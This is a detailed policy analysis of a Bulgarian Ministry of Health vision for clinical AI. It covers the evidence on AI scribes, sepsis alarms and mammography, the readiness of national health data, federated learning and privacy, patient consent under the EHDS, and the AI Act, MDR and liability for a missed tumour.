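Clinicians who used an AI scribe in the American study saw one more patient every two weeks, which brought in an extra $167 in revenue per clinician per month. The hospital still has to pay for the software out of that, and Mass General Brigham calls the increase nominal. A Bulgarian GP would probably earn even less from extra visits, because most of a GP's income there comes from a fixed payment per registered patient. Patients might still benefit if GPs saw more of them.

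The ministry wants to count shorter hospital stays as a financial gain. The trials that Yin and colleagues pooled showed no clear effect of predictive alarms on length of stay. The estimate was 1% shorter, with a range from 53% shorter to 108% longer. CONCERN, however, shortened stays. Bulgaria's public insurer pays hospitals for a whole course of treatment, not for each day, so a shorter stay doesn't automatically save it money.

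Breast screening has the best case for savings because AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. A hospital saves money only if it then employs fewer radiologists or pays for less overtime. It may be wiser to have them read scans that are now waiting, which helps patients but leaves the budget unchanged. AI can also increase costs. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert in Copenhagen would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%.

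The ministry's claim about all processes is therefore wrong as it stands. The ministry could defend a much narrower claim, that AI saves radiologists' time in breast screening where two readers check each mammogram, and saves some doctors a modest amount of time on notes. It could reasonably pilot AI for dispatch and sepsis, but it has no good basis for promising savings there.

### What a test in Bulgaria would have to measure

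Few of these results come from countries like Bulgaria. The nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed took place in the United States, Taiwan and Thailand. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies that developed a dispatch model had tested it on independent data, such as data from another region.

The Swedish dispatch model would have to be retrained on Bulgarian calls, because 1,432 of the 2,367 pieces of information it uses are words or pairs of words that Swedish nurses typed. Spangler and colleagues think the benefit might be larger where dispatchers have less medical training than these nurses, but such dispatchers may also type notes that are less useful to the model.

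The Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of skipping a local test. American hospitals were already using it widely when independent researchers found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alarms were right, so a nurse would have to answer about eight alarms to find one real case.

A Bulgarian hospital could find this out cheaply by running a program for a few months without showing staff its scores, so that it could not affect anyone's care. Afterwards the hospital would check how many sepsis cases the program had caught, how many hours before the doctors it had caught them, and how many alarms each nurse would have received per shift. It should do this separately for men and women, for older patients and for each type of hospital.

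A silent test can't show whether staff would act on the alarms. To test that, several hospitals would have to switch the program on in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. They should record the time until patients get antibiotics, unnecessary antibiotic use, transfers to intensive care, deaths and extra work for staff. For an AI scribe, the hospital should instead measure the minutes saved after subtracting correction time, and count the errors doctors missed in Bulgarian notes.

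Bulgaria doesn't need to repeat every foreign trial. Interval cancers are so rare that the MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and still left the effect uncertain. For mammography, it would be enough to run the software on old Bulgarian images from women whose later health is known, and to rely on MASAI for the rest. At about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, this test would still need roughly 16,000 consecutive mammograms to include 100 cancers. Few Bulgarian hospitals could collect that many alone, so the ministry's proposed validation platform would be useful.

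Testing also has to continue because both the software and the evidence change quickly. The vision is current to the end of 2025. Since then, MASAI's results on interval cancers and the Swedish dispatch trial have been published, and TREWS has received its American clearance. MASAI used an older version of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% for both versions.

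An update can therefore improve one result without changing another, and some updates may make a program worse. A program can also get worse without an update, when doctors start writing their notes differently or the mix of patients changes. The Swedish dispatch team watched for this throughout its trial and retrained the model once, early on, when its performance seemed to be declining. A Bulgarian hospital would need somebody with the time and data to do the same.

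## Whether the data and systems are ready

Testing or retraining a program on Bulgarian patients requires records that a computer can read and compare. Bulgarian doctors already send their records to one central system in one format, so the country has a better starting point than the ministry's description of its health data as fragmentary and badly connected suggests. The weak points are scans, the accuracy of diagnoses and researchers' access to the data.

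### What the national system holds

The state company Information Services built the National Health Information System (NHIS), a platform for storing and exchanging medical documents. The NHIS sets a standard format and common codes for these documents, according to its *Everything about healthcare in one place*. When a GP examines a patient, the practice's software puts the entry into the standard format and sends it to the NHIS, which adds it to the patient's electronic record. Hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies also send documents. By 30 April 2025, almost 400 hospitals had joined and the system held more than 520 million documents, the OECD reports.

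GPs recorded nearly 16.2 million of about 29 million examinations in the first seven months of 2025, according to his.bg. Their records suit a program that predicts heart disease, which needs data from years of ordinary visits, prescriptions and blood tests more than data from a week in hospital.

Doctors must by law register every record, whoever pays for the visit. NHIS (2024) noted that the public insurer was still paying for most of the examinations recorded in the system. The insurer may simply pay for most visits, but doctors may also register private visits less often. If so, a patient whose cardiologist didn't register a visit she paid for in cash would look healthier to an AI program than she is.

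Patients' older medical history is less complete. In 2025 the Ministry of Health added past vaccinations to the records of more than 4 million people, according to its activity report. Patients could see their dental examinations only from October 2026, when the ministry announced a module that shows the state of each tooth.

The diagnoses also need checking. Doctors' submissions to his.bg show 75,275 people with type 1 diabetes and more than 740,000 with type 2. The type 1 figure is over 1% of the population, which looks too high, since the disease affects around half a percent or less in most European countries. Some doctors may be choosing the type 1 code for type 2 patients who inject insulin, because the tenth edition of the international disease classification calls that category "insulin-dependent" diabetes. A program trained on the codes would learn this mistake, though a person reading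 the whole record would probably notice it.

Some records may describe care that never happened. On 1 August 2026 Information Services began letting patients report irregularities in their own records by phone. Patients sent 1,760 reports in a month, and the insurer opened 560 checks, according to Дума's *1760 сигнала за нарушения са подадени през еЗдраве за месец* (2026). A report doesn't prove that a record is false, and 1,760 is very few compared with hundreds of millions of documents. But most patients never look at their records, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors.

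### Who can open a record

Patients read their records in the eZdrave app. It had 485,000 active users in October 2026, up by half in six months, according to Cross.bg's *Над 750 000 здравни досиета вече са достъпни през еЗдраве* (2026). Including children whose parents follow their profiles, the app covered more than 750,000 people, or roughly 12% of the population. The OECD's review, which counted only 130,000 active users, is out of date on this point.

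People still need an electronic signature or an office visit to activate the app, an obstacle the OECD named. Information Services has sent mobile teams to workplaces and hospitals, but they reached only about 7,000 people in three months, according to Information Services' *The health records of nearly 500,000 users are accessible through eZdrave* (2026). The most active users are women aged 31 to 50, who are not the people most likely to have a stroke.

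In November 2025 the minister of electronic governance, Valentin Mundrov, said he expected people to be able to follow their elderly parents' records within a year (NHIS, 2025). Cross.bg's October 2026 account mentions linked profiles only for children.

Until April 2026, mainly GPs and the committees that assess disability could open a patient's full record, according to his.bg. Since then, patients have been able to give any other doctor access by choosing the doctor from a list or approving the doctor's request.

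A hospital program that warns of dangerous drug combinations will miss tablets the GP prescribed last month if it can read only the hospital's own files. The new function lets the patient open his record to a named doctor, such as the cardiologist, but not to software running in the background for everyone on the ward. An unconscious patient can't approve a request. The ministry would have to decide whether a program may read whatever the treating doctor may read, and the vision doesn't address this.

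### Scans, ward measurements and results

The documents that the OECD and Information Services list are mostly text, codes and laboratory values. A program that reads mammograms needs the images and each woman's later diagnosis.

The ministry has planned a separate system for this, the national digital platform for medical diagnostics. The Health Ministry's *Инвестиция 5* (2023) ("Investment 5") describes it as covering digital diagnostics in every medical specialty, with full integration into the NHIS. The platform would make it possible to build a database of digital images and process them for further purposes. Developers of medical AI would ask for something very similar. In 2025 the ministry upgraded the equipment and the secure network between hospitals that the platform needs, according to its activity report. A Bulgarian official also entered the platform in the OECD's database of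 AI policies, where *Development and implementation of the National Digital Platform for Medical Diagnostics* (2025) lists its aim as better diagnosis and treatment of major diseases.

Neither the activity report nor the database entry gives the number of stored images. The vision doesn't mention the platform, although the same ministry is responsible for both and half of the vision's radiology plans would depend on a similar platform.

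Sepsis alarms need measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure every few hours. Wards record these on paper or in the hospital's own software, and the NHIS, as a national store of finished documents, isn't well suited to holding them. Some hospitals may therefore be ready for a sepsis pilot and others not, whatever the state of the NHIS.

Bulgaria also has little data on the results of care. According to the OECD, it judges care largely by measures such as vaccination rates and numbers of beds and staff, and lacks reliable indicators of quality. A hospital will struggle to tell whether a new program has reduced avoidable complications if nobody routinely counts them.

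### AI already in Bulgarian hospitals

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health counts surgical robots, remote consultations and online booking as AI in use, but these can all work without AI. The ministry names no hospital that uses software to read scans, predict illness or write notes, and it reports no results for any system.

The examples are also weak evidence of modern technology in general. A few university hospitals can own robots while keyhole surgery, a much older innovation, is still uncommon in most of the country. Bulgarian surgeons removed the appendix by keyhole surgery 12.5 times per 100,000 people in 2023, against an OECD average of 98.5, and the OECD interprets such figures as a sign of difficulty in adopting new techniques. Remote consultations are not widespread either, according to the OECD.

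Interest in clinical AI is easier to document than its use. Zdrave.net reported that AI would be one of the main subjects of the joint Balkan and Bulgarian radiology congress in October 2026. Some hospitals and private imaging centres quite possibly use clinical AI without announcing it, because manufacturers now build it into scanners and the software that displays images. But without a named product, a number of patients and a count of errors, others cannot learn from that use.

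The ministry could settle this cheaply by asking every hospital which machine-learning programs it uses, which versions, for how many patients, and what staff do when a program is wrong. The answers would also show whether anyone at the hospital has this information.

### Sharing a model instead of records

For research and development, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health proposes that hospitals keep their data on site and share only model parameters, the numbers a program adjusts as it learns. Engineers call this federated learning, although the term doesn't appear in the vision.

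Suppose hospitals in Sofia, Plovdiv and Vidin want a program that finds strokes on CT scans. A coordinator sends all three the same untrained model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, which changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters. It sends back the new parameters, but no scans. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and sends out the updated model for another round. Real models have millions of parameters, but the table follows one, which starts at 0.50.

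| Hospital | Scans | Value after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Plovdiv | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Vidin | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| New shared value | 10,000 | | 0.57 |

After many rounds, the model has learned from 10,000 scans, though no hospital has seen another's. The coordinator's computer holds no patient files for a hacker to steal. This is an advantage, particularly for small hospitals that could never train a model alone.

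The example also shows that the shared model may work worst in the kind of hospital the ministry most wants to help. Vidin's scans raised the value to 0.90, perhaps because its scanner is older or its patients arrive later, but the shared value ended up close to Sofia's. Each hospital can reduce this problem by training the final model a little more on its own scans. Either way, the model's errors should be measured separately at each hospital.

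Parameters can also leak information about patients. For example, Vidin might train a much simpler model, which calculates risk as *a* × age + *b* × blood pressure + *c*, for one step on a single patient aged 67 with a blood pressure of 150. The usual training method changes *a* by 67 times as much as *c*, and *b* by 150 times as much. Anyone who sees the three changes can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's age and blood pressure. With 1,000 patients, the changes blend together and this method works less well. Image models are harder to reverse, but they have the same weakness when an update comes from only a few images.

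A trained model can also leak patient information. If it is noticeably more confident about scans it was trained on than about new ones, someone who already has a person's scan may be able to work out that the person was in the training group. If the model was trained only on HIV patients, that would reveal the person's diagnosis.

One partial remedy is for hospitals to hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, Sofia adds 5 and Plovdiv subtracts 5, and every other pair does the same with its own number, so the coordinator learns only the sum. But with just three hospitals, Sofia and Plovdiv could together subtract their own contributions from the sum and recover Vidin's. Hospitals can also add noise that doesn't cancel out, which protects patients better but makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases.

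Federated learning doesn't correct bad records. If doctors in three hospitals use the diabetes codes differently, the model trains on inconsistent data. Nobody outside a hospital can inspect its scans to find out why its model updates look strange.

It is also unclear how keeping data in hospitals fits with the rest of the vision. Under Chapter 5.3, a protected environment would store data from the NHIS, hospitals, GPs, emergency centres, laboratories and registers under common rules. Under Chapter 8.3, researchers would get access to data in a protected environment, but hospitals would keep all their data local. A country can sensibly do both, for example by using the central store for prescriptions and federated learning for scans, but the ministry would have to specify which method applies to which data.

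### Removing the name is not enough

The ministry uses "anonymised" and "pseudonymised" rather loosely, and in one place writes "pseudo-anonymised". The difference has practical consequences.

When data are pseudonymised, codes replace names, and somebody keeps a key that links each code to a name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats such data as personal for anyone who can reasonably trace the person. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymised data, from which nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

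Deleting the name and number rarely makes health data anonymous. In 2025 the ministry created an NHIS module for rare diseases, and an entry there for a 54-year-old woman with a particular disease in a named village would identify her to her neighbours. Anonymising the entry would mean replacing the village with a region and the age with a range, or leaving her out, and each step makes the data less useful.

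Researchers often need a code that links each patient's records. To check whether a program missed a cancer on a 2026 mammogram, they must find the same woman's diagnosis in 2028, which they can't do if the data are truly anonymous. The Bulgarian Ministry of Health promises in its introduction to anonymise the data used both to train AI systems and to run them. Clinical systems can't run on anonymised data, because a sepsis alarm has to identify the patient who is ill.

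### Consent in advance or a right to refuse

In chapter 8.3, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health requires patients' informed consent for data sharing, for both primary use (the patient's own care) and secondary use such as research or product development. The mention of primary use suggests that the rule covers more than anonymised statistics, since nobody can treat a patient with those. However, the requirement follows a passage on sending statistically anonymised data abroad, so the ministry may have meant it to apply only there. Chapter VI also asks for consent to both uses when data move between countries.

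The EHDS, the EU regulation on health data, instead lets people opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, under Article 71. If they do nothing, a researcher or company can apply to a national body for a permit to use their data. Article 53 expressly permits training and testing algorithms, while Article 54 forbids uses such as advertising or raising someone's insurance premium.

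| | The vision | The EHDS |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary use | Consent beforehand | Allowed with a permit unless the person opts out |
| The patient's own care | Consent beforehand | Professionals have access, and the patient can restrict it |
| Where researchers work | Protected environment, or only parameters leave the hospital | Secure environment under the national body's control |
| Form of the data | Mostly described as anonymised | Anonymised, or pseudonymised where the purpose requires it |
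| Start | No date | 26 March 2029 for most secondary use |

Bulgaria can't simply choose the stricter rule, because the regulation's preamble says that member states may no longer require consent for secondary use under the EHDS. They may add safeguards for some especially sensitive data, including genetic data and data from biobanks and wellness apps. They may also pass a law that lets public bodies use the data of people who opted out, for important public purposes and under strict conditions. Hospitals that share data outside the EHDS, for example under a private contract with a software company, could still ask for consent. The ministry has more freedom before March 2029, and the secondary-use rules for genetic data start only in 2031.

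The consent rule conflicts with the EHDS, but mostly in the last two years of the vision's period. The ministry lists the EHDS among the laws it will follow, so the rule looks more like an oversight than a deliberate challenge to EU law. Keeping all data in the hospital would also conflict with the regulation, which obliges hospitals to make data available once the national body has granted a permit.

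There is a reasonable case for requiring patients' consent. Patients tell doctors things they would tell nobody else in order to get well, not to help a company build a product. Bulgarians also have some reason to be wary of institutions. In a 2024 survey that the OECD cites, 49% thought corruption was widespread in their health system, compared with an EU average of 27%. An opt-out protects only people who have heard of it, so those who know least about their rights are likely to be the least protected.

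The main argument against requiring consent is that the people who give it differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 patients have had a stroke, 1,000 of them in villages. If 60% of the townspeople and 20% of the villagers agree, researchers get 5,400 records from towns and 200 from villages. The villagers' share falls from 10% to under 4%, and the program learns very little about them. If patients are instead included unless they opt out, and 5% of each group does so, the share stays at 10%. Collecting consent through eZdrave would make the bias worse, given who uses the app. The ministry's consent rule would therefore make it hard to follow its own principle of fairness, which calls for training data that represent the population.

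Requiring patients' consent to use their data for their own care is even harder to defend as a general rule. An emergency doctor needs to know immediately if a patient takes a blood thinner, and the patient may be unable to consent.

On balance, the opt-out seems the better rule for secondary use, provided people can use it. Most people in Bulgaria don't have the app, so they need to be able to opt out with a form at their GP's practice as well as in the app. They also need to be told plainly that companies may apply for their data, since a patient who learns this from the news may opt out of everything.

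### Protecting the systems

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health wants the state to treat healthcare as critical infrastructure, with encryption, access control, login records and protection from attacks built in from the start. In 2025 it strengthened the encryption of sensitive data in the NHIS and arranged for a full record of actions in the system, according to its activity report. That record would help to catch employees who look up people they know, but only if someone checks it.

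Protecting the central NHIS doesn't protect a municipal hospital with one computer technician. An attacker who gets into the hospital's network may not need access to the NHIS to do harm. Altered files could do more immediate harm than stolen ones. If someone changes an allergy record or a laboratory value, a program will use the false information, and the doctor may too.

A single central store of patient data is easier to protect well, but a breach could expose millions of people. Keeping the data in hundreds of local stores limits the loss from each breach but gives attackers hundreds of targets. Federated learning adds software and an outside connection to every hospital that takes part. Information Services offers round-the-clock security monitoring. Small hospitals can't staff a night shift of their own, so extending such a service to them would probably help more than another set of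 requirements. The vision doesn't promise such a service or say who would pay for it.

### Signs that Bulgaria is ready

How easily researchers can get data is probably the best single test of readiness. The OECD says secondary use of NHIS data is technically possible but slow. The new modules this requires are due by 2030 under the national e-health strategy, but most of the EHDS rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, so Bulgaria could be late. The ministry could start now with one modest request, such as five years of pseudonymised records of diabetes patients, and publish how many weeks it took. Under the EHDS, the national body will normally have three months to decide on a complete application.

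The accuracy of the records is just as easy to test. Doctors could compare 1,000 randomly chosen NHIS records with the original files in practices and hospitals, counting wrong codes, missing private visits and treatments that never took place. Most projects can still work if one diagnosis in fifty is wrong, but if it is one in five, the ministry should fix the coding before it pays anyone to train a model.

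Three hospitals could test federated learning by training a model on a task with known answers, then comparing it with a model trained on the same scans in one secure place. One of the three should be small, and they should hire an attacker to try to extract patient data from the model updates. A hospital that wants to run clinical AI should also switch off its network for a day, under supervision, and check whether staff can still find out each patient's allergies.

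## Which laws apply and who answers for harm

A hospital needs to know what the law requires before it uses an AI program, and who pays if the program contributes to a wrong diagnosis. Most of the requirements come from two EU regulations, the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which governs medical devices, including software. The ministry's legal reasoning is weakest on compensation, which depends mainly on Bulgarian law and the EU's Product Liability Directive.

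### Which medical uses are high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Medical software can be classed as high-risk through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or through a list in the Act itself.

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Rule 11 of Annex VIII puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) must check devices in these classes before they go on sale. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI software that needs this check is high-risk.

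Annex III of the AI Act lists further high-risk uses, including ranking emergency calls, dispatching ambulances, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and deciding for a public authority who is eligible for public services such as healthcare.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours on X-rays | Yes | Medical device in class IIa or higher |
| Sepsis alarm | Yes | Medical device in class IIa or higher |
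| Ranking emergency calls | Yes | Listed in Annex III |
| Deciding whether the public insurer pays for a treatment | Probably | Annex III covers eligibility for public healthcare |
| Therapy by chatbot | Depends | The maker's stated purpose and the device class decide |
| Planning beds and operating theatres | Usually not | No medical purpose, and not in Annex III |
| Drafting notes from a conversation | Usually not | No medical purpose if it only records what people said |

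The Bulgarian Ministry of Health writes that clinical platforms fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. This is true of most of them, because little diagnostic software stays below class IIa. Missing a high-risk system could do more damage than wrongly labelling one as high-risk. A program that decides on prior authorisations deals with money, so it would probably count as administrative under the ministry's scheme but high-risk under the AI Act. An official who relied on the vision might buy it without the necessary checks.

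How both laws apply to a program depends heavily on the purpose its maker states. If a company sells a program that predicts tomorrow's discharges for planning beds, it is probably neither a medical device nor high-risk. If the company advertises the same program to help doctors decide whether a patient is well enough to go home, it is a medical device. A hospital should therefore read the stated purpose before it buys a program, and make sure staff use it only for that purpose.

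The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, slightly narrowed the high-risk category. AI built into a device no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims, unless its failure would endanger health. A feature that helps a technician find the right menu on a CT scanner would probably leave the high-risk category, but stand-alone software that reads X-rays would remain in it because the software is itself the device.

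### What makers and hospitals must do

Most of the duties fall on the maker. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must assess its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works, and show that it is accurate and secure. The system must log its own operation and allow a person to oversee it. After the sale, the maker must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. For a medical device, the notified body checks the AI Act's technical requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the maker doesn't need two certificates.

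A hospital's duties are lighter than the maker's and come mainly from Article 26. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and, if the system seems dangerous, stop using it and tell the maker. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. For a sepsis alarm, that means a named person who can have it switched off at night, which fits the ministry's "who–what–when" rule well. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, though awareness alone doesn't protect them from it.

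The hospital has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is very short for medicine, because a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

Hospitals have had a duty on AI literacy since February 2025, which the omnibus has since softened. They must now take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The ministry's condition that everyone involved already have the necessary literacy is much stricter than EU law.

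The ministry also goes further than the AI Act on informing patients. The Act obliges users of Annex III systems to inform the people affected, and Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Neither rule covers X-ray software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so Bulgaria couldn't rely on the Act to make hospitals tell every patient when AI has helped to read a scan.

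The omnibus lets hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in a high-risk system. They may do this only where it is strictly necessary and other data won't do, and they must protect the data and delete them afterwards. This would help with the fairness audits the ministry wants, though the rule doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

Under Article 25, a hospital also takes on the maker's duties, even unintentionally, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary program a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own scans runs the same risk. The original supplier must normally provide information and technical access, but the omnibus exempts it if it clearly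 specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. Small hospitals should check for such a clause before they adapt a cheap general tool.

### The dates now in force

When the ministry published the vision, the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. Parliament and the Council postponed both dates through the omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

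| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and the duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as ranking emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

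Some emergency triage software is both a medical device and an Annex III system. The omnibus requires it to go through the MDR's assessment but sets no separate start date for it, so its maker would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a product, such as an X-ray program, before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares hospitals from replacing working software, but it also gives makers a reason not to improve old models. The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for public authorities. Bulgaria's state hospitals may not count as public authorities because they are legally companies, but the state-funded emergency centres fit that description better.

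Hospitals could thus run pilots for well over a year before the AI Act's main safeguards apply, though the MDR and data protection law already apply. A careful hospital could write the later duties into its purchase contracts now, especially access to logs and notice of every update.

### The unfinished revision of the MDR

The 2028 date may change. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out simpler rules for medical devices. It would also change the list in Annex I of the AI Act that links the Act to the MDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that device rules would then become the main framework for medical AI.

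The MDR is now in Section A of that list, so the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to medical devices. The proposal would move it to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly and AI requirements must be set through the product's own law. The omnibus has already made this move for machinery. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reports that Parliament wanted such a move for devices too, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. The association now hopes the MDR revision will make the change.

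The industry has a fair point about paperwork, since proving the same thing under two laws costs a company money without making its product safer. The omnibus already addresses part of this problem by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it can limit because device law protects people equally well.

In its press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German association of testing companies opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing, but the concern is reasonable. The MDR mostly regulates makers and sellers. If devices were taken out and the revised rules didn't fill the gap, EU law would not require a hospital to appoint a trained overseer for its X-ray software, but it would still require an emergency centre to appoint one for software that ranks calls.

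The revision was not law in early December 2026. The Council was still working on it in June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament's public health committee has since approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament is due to vote in December. Parliament must then agree on a final text with the Council. Bulgarian hospitals should plan for August 2028 but avoid long contracts that assume the rules won't change.

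### How far Bulgaria has got

EU countries had to name the authorities that supervise the AI Act by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can start infringement proceedings against those that didn't. Bulgaria had completed only a small part of the work by early February 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronic Governance's reply to BTA.

The government had named seven bodies to protect fundamental rights, including the ombudsman and the commissions for data protection and against discrimination. It had not named a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and can order their withdrawal, or a notifying authority, which authorises and monitors notified bodies. The ministry had drafted a decision giving the notifying role to the Bulgarian Accreditation Service but had not submitted it to the cabinet. The government also had no rules on penalties. An interdepartmental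 group was supposed to write the national framework by March 2026 but had not started work.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Bulgaria*, an overview available in March, still listed both authorities as missing. Bulgaria was not unusual. By 17 June 2026, only nine member states had named both, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act.

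A national bill on the use and development of AI would name the authorities and set up supervision and penalties. Hospitals can't rely on the bill unless parliament passes it, but the AI Act applies in Bulgaria either way.

The delay may matter less than it seems for medical devices, because Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance of AI in devices to the authority that already supervises those devices, unless the country chooses another. In Bulgaria that is the Bulgarian Drug Agency, which has an office, inspectors and a list of products but would still need people who can judge a machine-learning model. Software that ranks emergency calls has no default authority if it isn't a medical device, so the government's decision about who supervises it is more urgent.

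The vision went for coordination to the Ministry of Electronic Governance, which had neither the staff nor the money to give the health ministry much help. It named a lack of experts and technical infrastructure among its main problems. It had proposed a €213,520 project to train officials and build a regulatory laboratory for AI, but the finance ministry rated the project a low priority. That rating looks short-sighted, because every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI, by 2 August 2027. The health ministry's shared test environments could be part of Bulgaria's sandbox, and the omnibus now also allows makers to test AI medical devices in real conditions outside a sandbox.

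### Errors in the ministry's legal chapter

In chapter VI, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health lists the EU's AI Act and European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation and writes that "transposing" them should provide for safe data exchange, audits, complaints, and liability and compensation for harm. But both are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without being transposed. Bulgaria's parliament only adds what they leave to each country, such as authorities, penalties and some procedures.

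This could be a slip of terminology, but the part about compensation is a more serious mistake. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but gives them no right to damages. The EHDS provides for compensation when someone breaks its rules on health data, but that doesn't help a patient whose tumour a program missed. The Commission proposed a directive on fault and AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Carrying out chapter VI in full would therefore not give Bulgaria a compensation scheme for wrong diagnoses.

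The Product Liability Directive comes closest, and Bulgaria does need to transpose it into national law. The ministry mentions it in the introduction as part of the EU framework but omits it from the legal chapter. That chapter also omits the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which companies must comply with to sell diagnostic software lawfully in the EU. The MDR appears only as an abbreviation in a passage on public-private partnerships.

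EU member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their case and requires companies to disclose evidence.

Bulgaria seems likely to miss the deadline. In its guide to the directive, available in April 2026, CMS listed no recent changes to the Consumer Protection Act, the main Bulgarian law on product liability. According to CMS, amendments to the act that took effect on 3 February 2026 concern general product safety and collective lawsuits instead. BTA's *Parliament Passes Bill to Amend Consumer Protection Act on First Reading* reports that a later bill deals with matters such as warranties and misleading environmental claims.

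A delay in transposing the directive would hurt patients, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. A Bulgarian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it couldn't create a disclosure procedure that contradicts that law. The patient might instead sue the state for the loss the delay caused, but getting money for cancer treatment this way would be slow.

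### A missed tumour

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with a cough has a chest X-ray. An AI tool with a valid MDR certificate marks nothing, and the radiologist looks at the image and agrees. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds that she has lung cancer, and doctors can see a small shadow on the old X-ray.

The woman could claim damages from the radiologist under Article 45 of Bulgaria's Obligations and Contracts Act, which makes people pay for harm they cause through their own fault. The law presumes fault unless the radiologist disproves it. But she still has to show that the radiologist fell below the standards of good practice, that she suffered harm, and that the missed shadow caused it.

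A missed tumour doesn't prove bad practice, since competent radiologists miss some. An expert who knows where the cancer was will find the shadow much more easily than someone reading the image for the first time. A fairer test would be to mix the X-ray with a hundred others, give them to several radiologists who don't know about the case, and count how many see the shadow.

Either side could use the AI's result. The radiologist could argue that she acted reasonably because a certified tool had also found nothing. The woman could reply that the manufacturer had warned about small tumours in the tool's instructions and told doctors to read every image themselves. If the instructions did contain such a warning, the woman would have the better argument.

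Article 49 of the same law makes the hospital liable for harm its staff cause at work, so the patient can sue it without depending on the doctor's personal wealth. She could also point to the hospital's own failings, such as untrained staff, a skipped update or a failure to follow up complaints about earlier misses. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's duties for hospitals could support this argument.

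Proving that the delay caused the harm can be the hardest part. Suppose 70 of 100 such patients survive for five years if doctors find the tumour on the first X-ray, and 40 do if they find it 14 months later. Of the 60 who die after a late diagnosis, 30 would have died even with an early one. If the woman dies, the chance that the delay caused her death is 50%. Some countries' courts would compensate her family for the lost chance of survival, while others would reject the claim because they require a probability above 50%.

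The Consumer Protection Act already makes producers strictly liable for injury and death caused by defective goods, according to CMS, so an injured patient doesn't have to prove that the producer was at fault. But lawyers disagree about whether standalone software counts as goods under the older rules. The new EU product liability directive settles this for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An X-ray tool already on the market by then would stay under the old law.

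She would still have to prove a defect, and one missed tumour isn't enough. A tool that its maker says finds 90% of tumours will miss one in ten even when it works as promised. It would be stronger evidence if the tool had missed 10 of 40 tumours at this hospital, where the stated accuracy implies about four misses. If the tool really found 90% and its errors were independent, a result that bad or worse would occur about once in 200 times. But the woman has only her own X-ray, and the hospital and the maker hold the figures for other patients.

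The directive helps with this in three ways. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. If the producer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The producer can try to rebut these presumptions.

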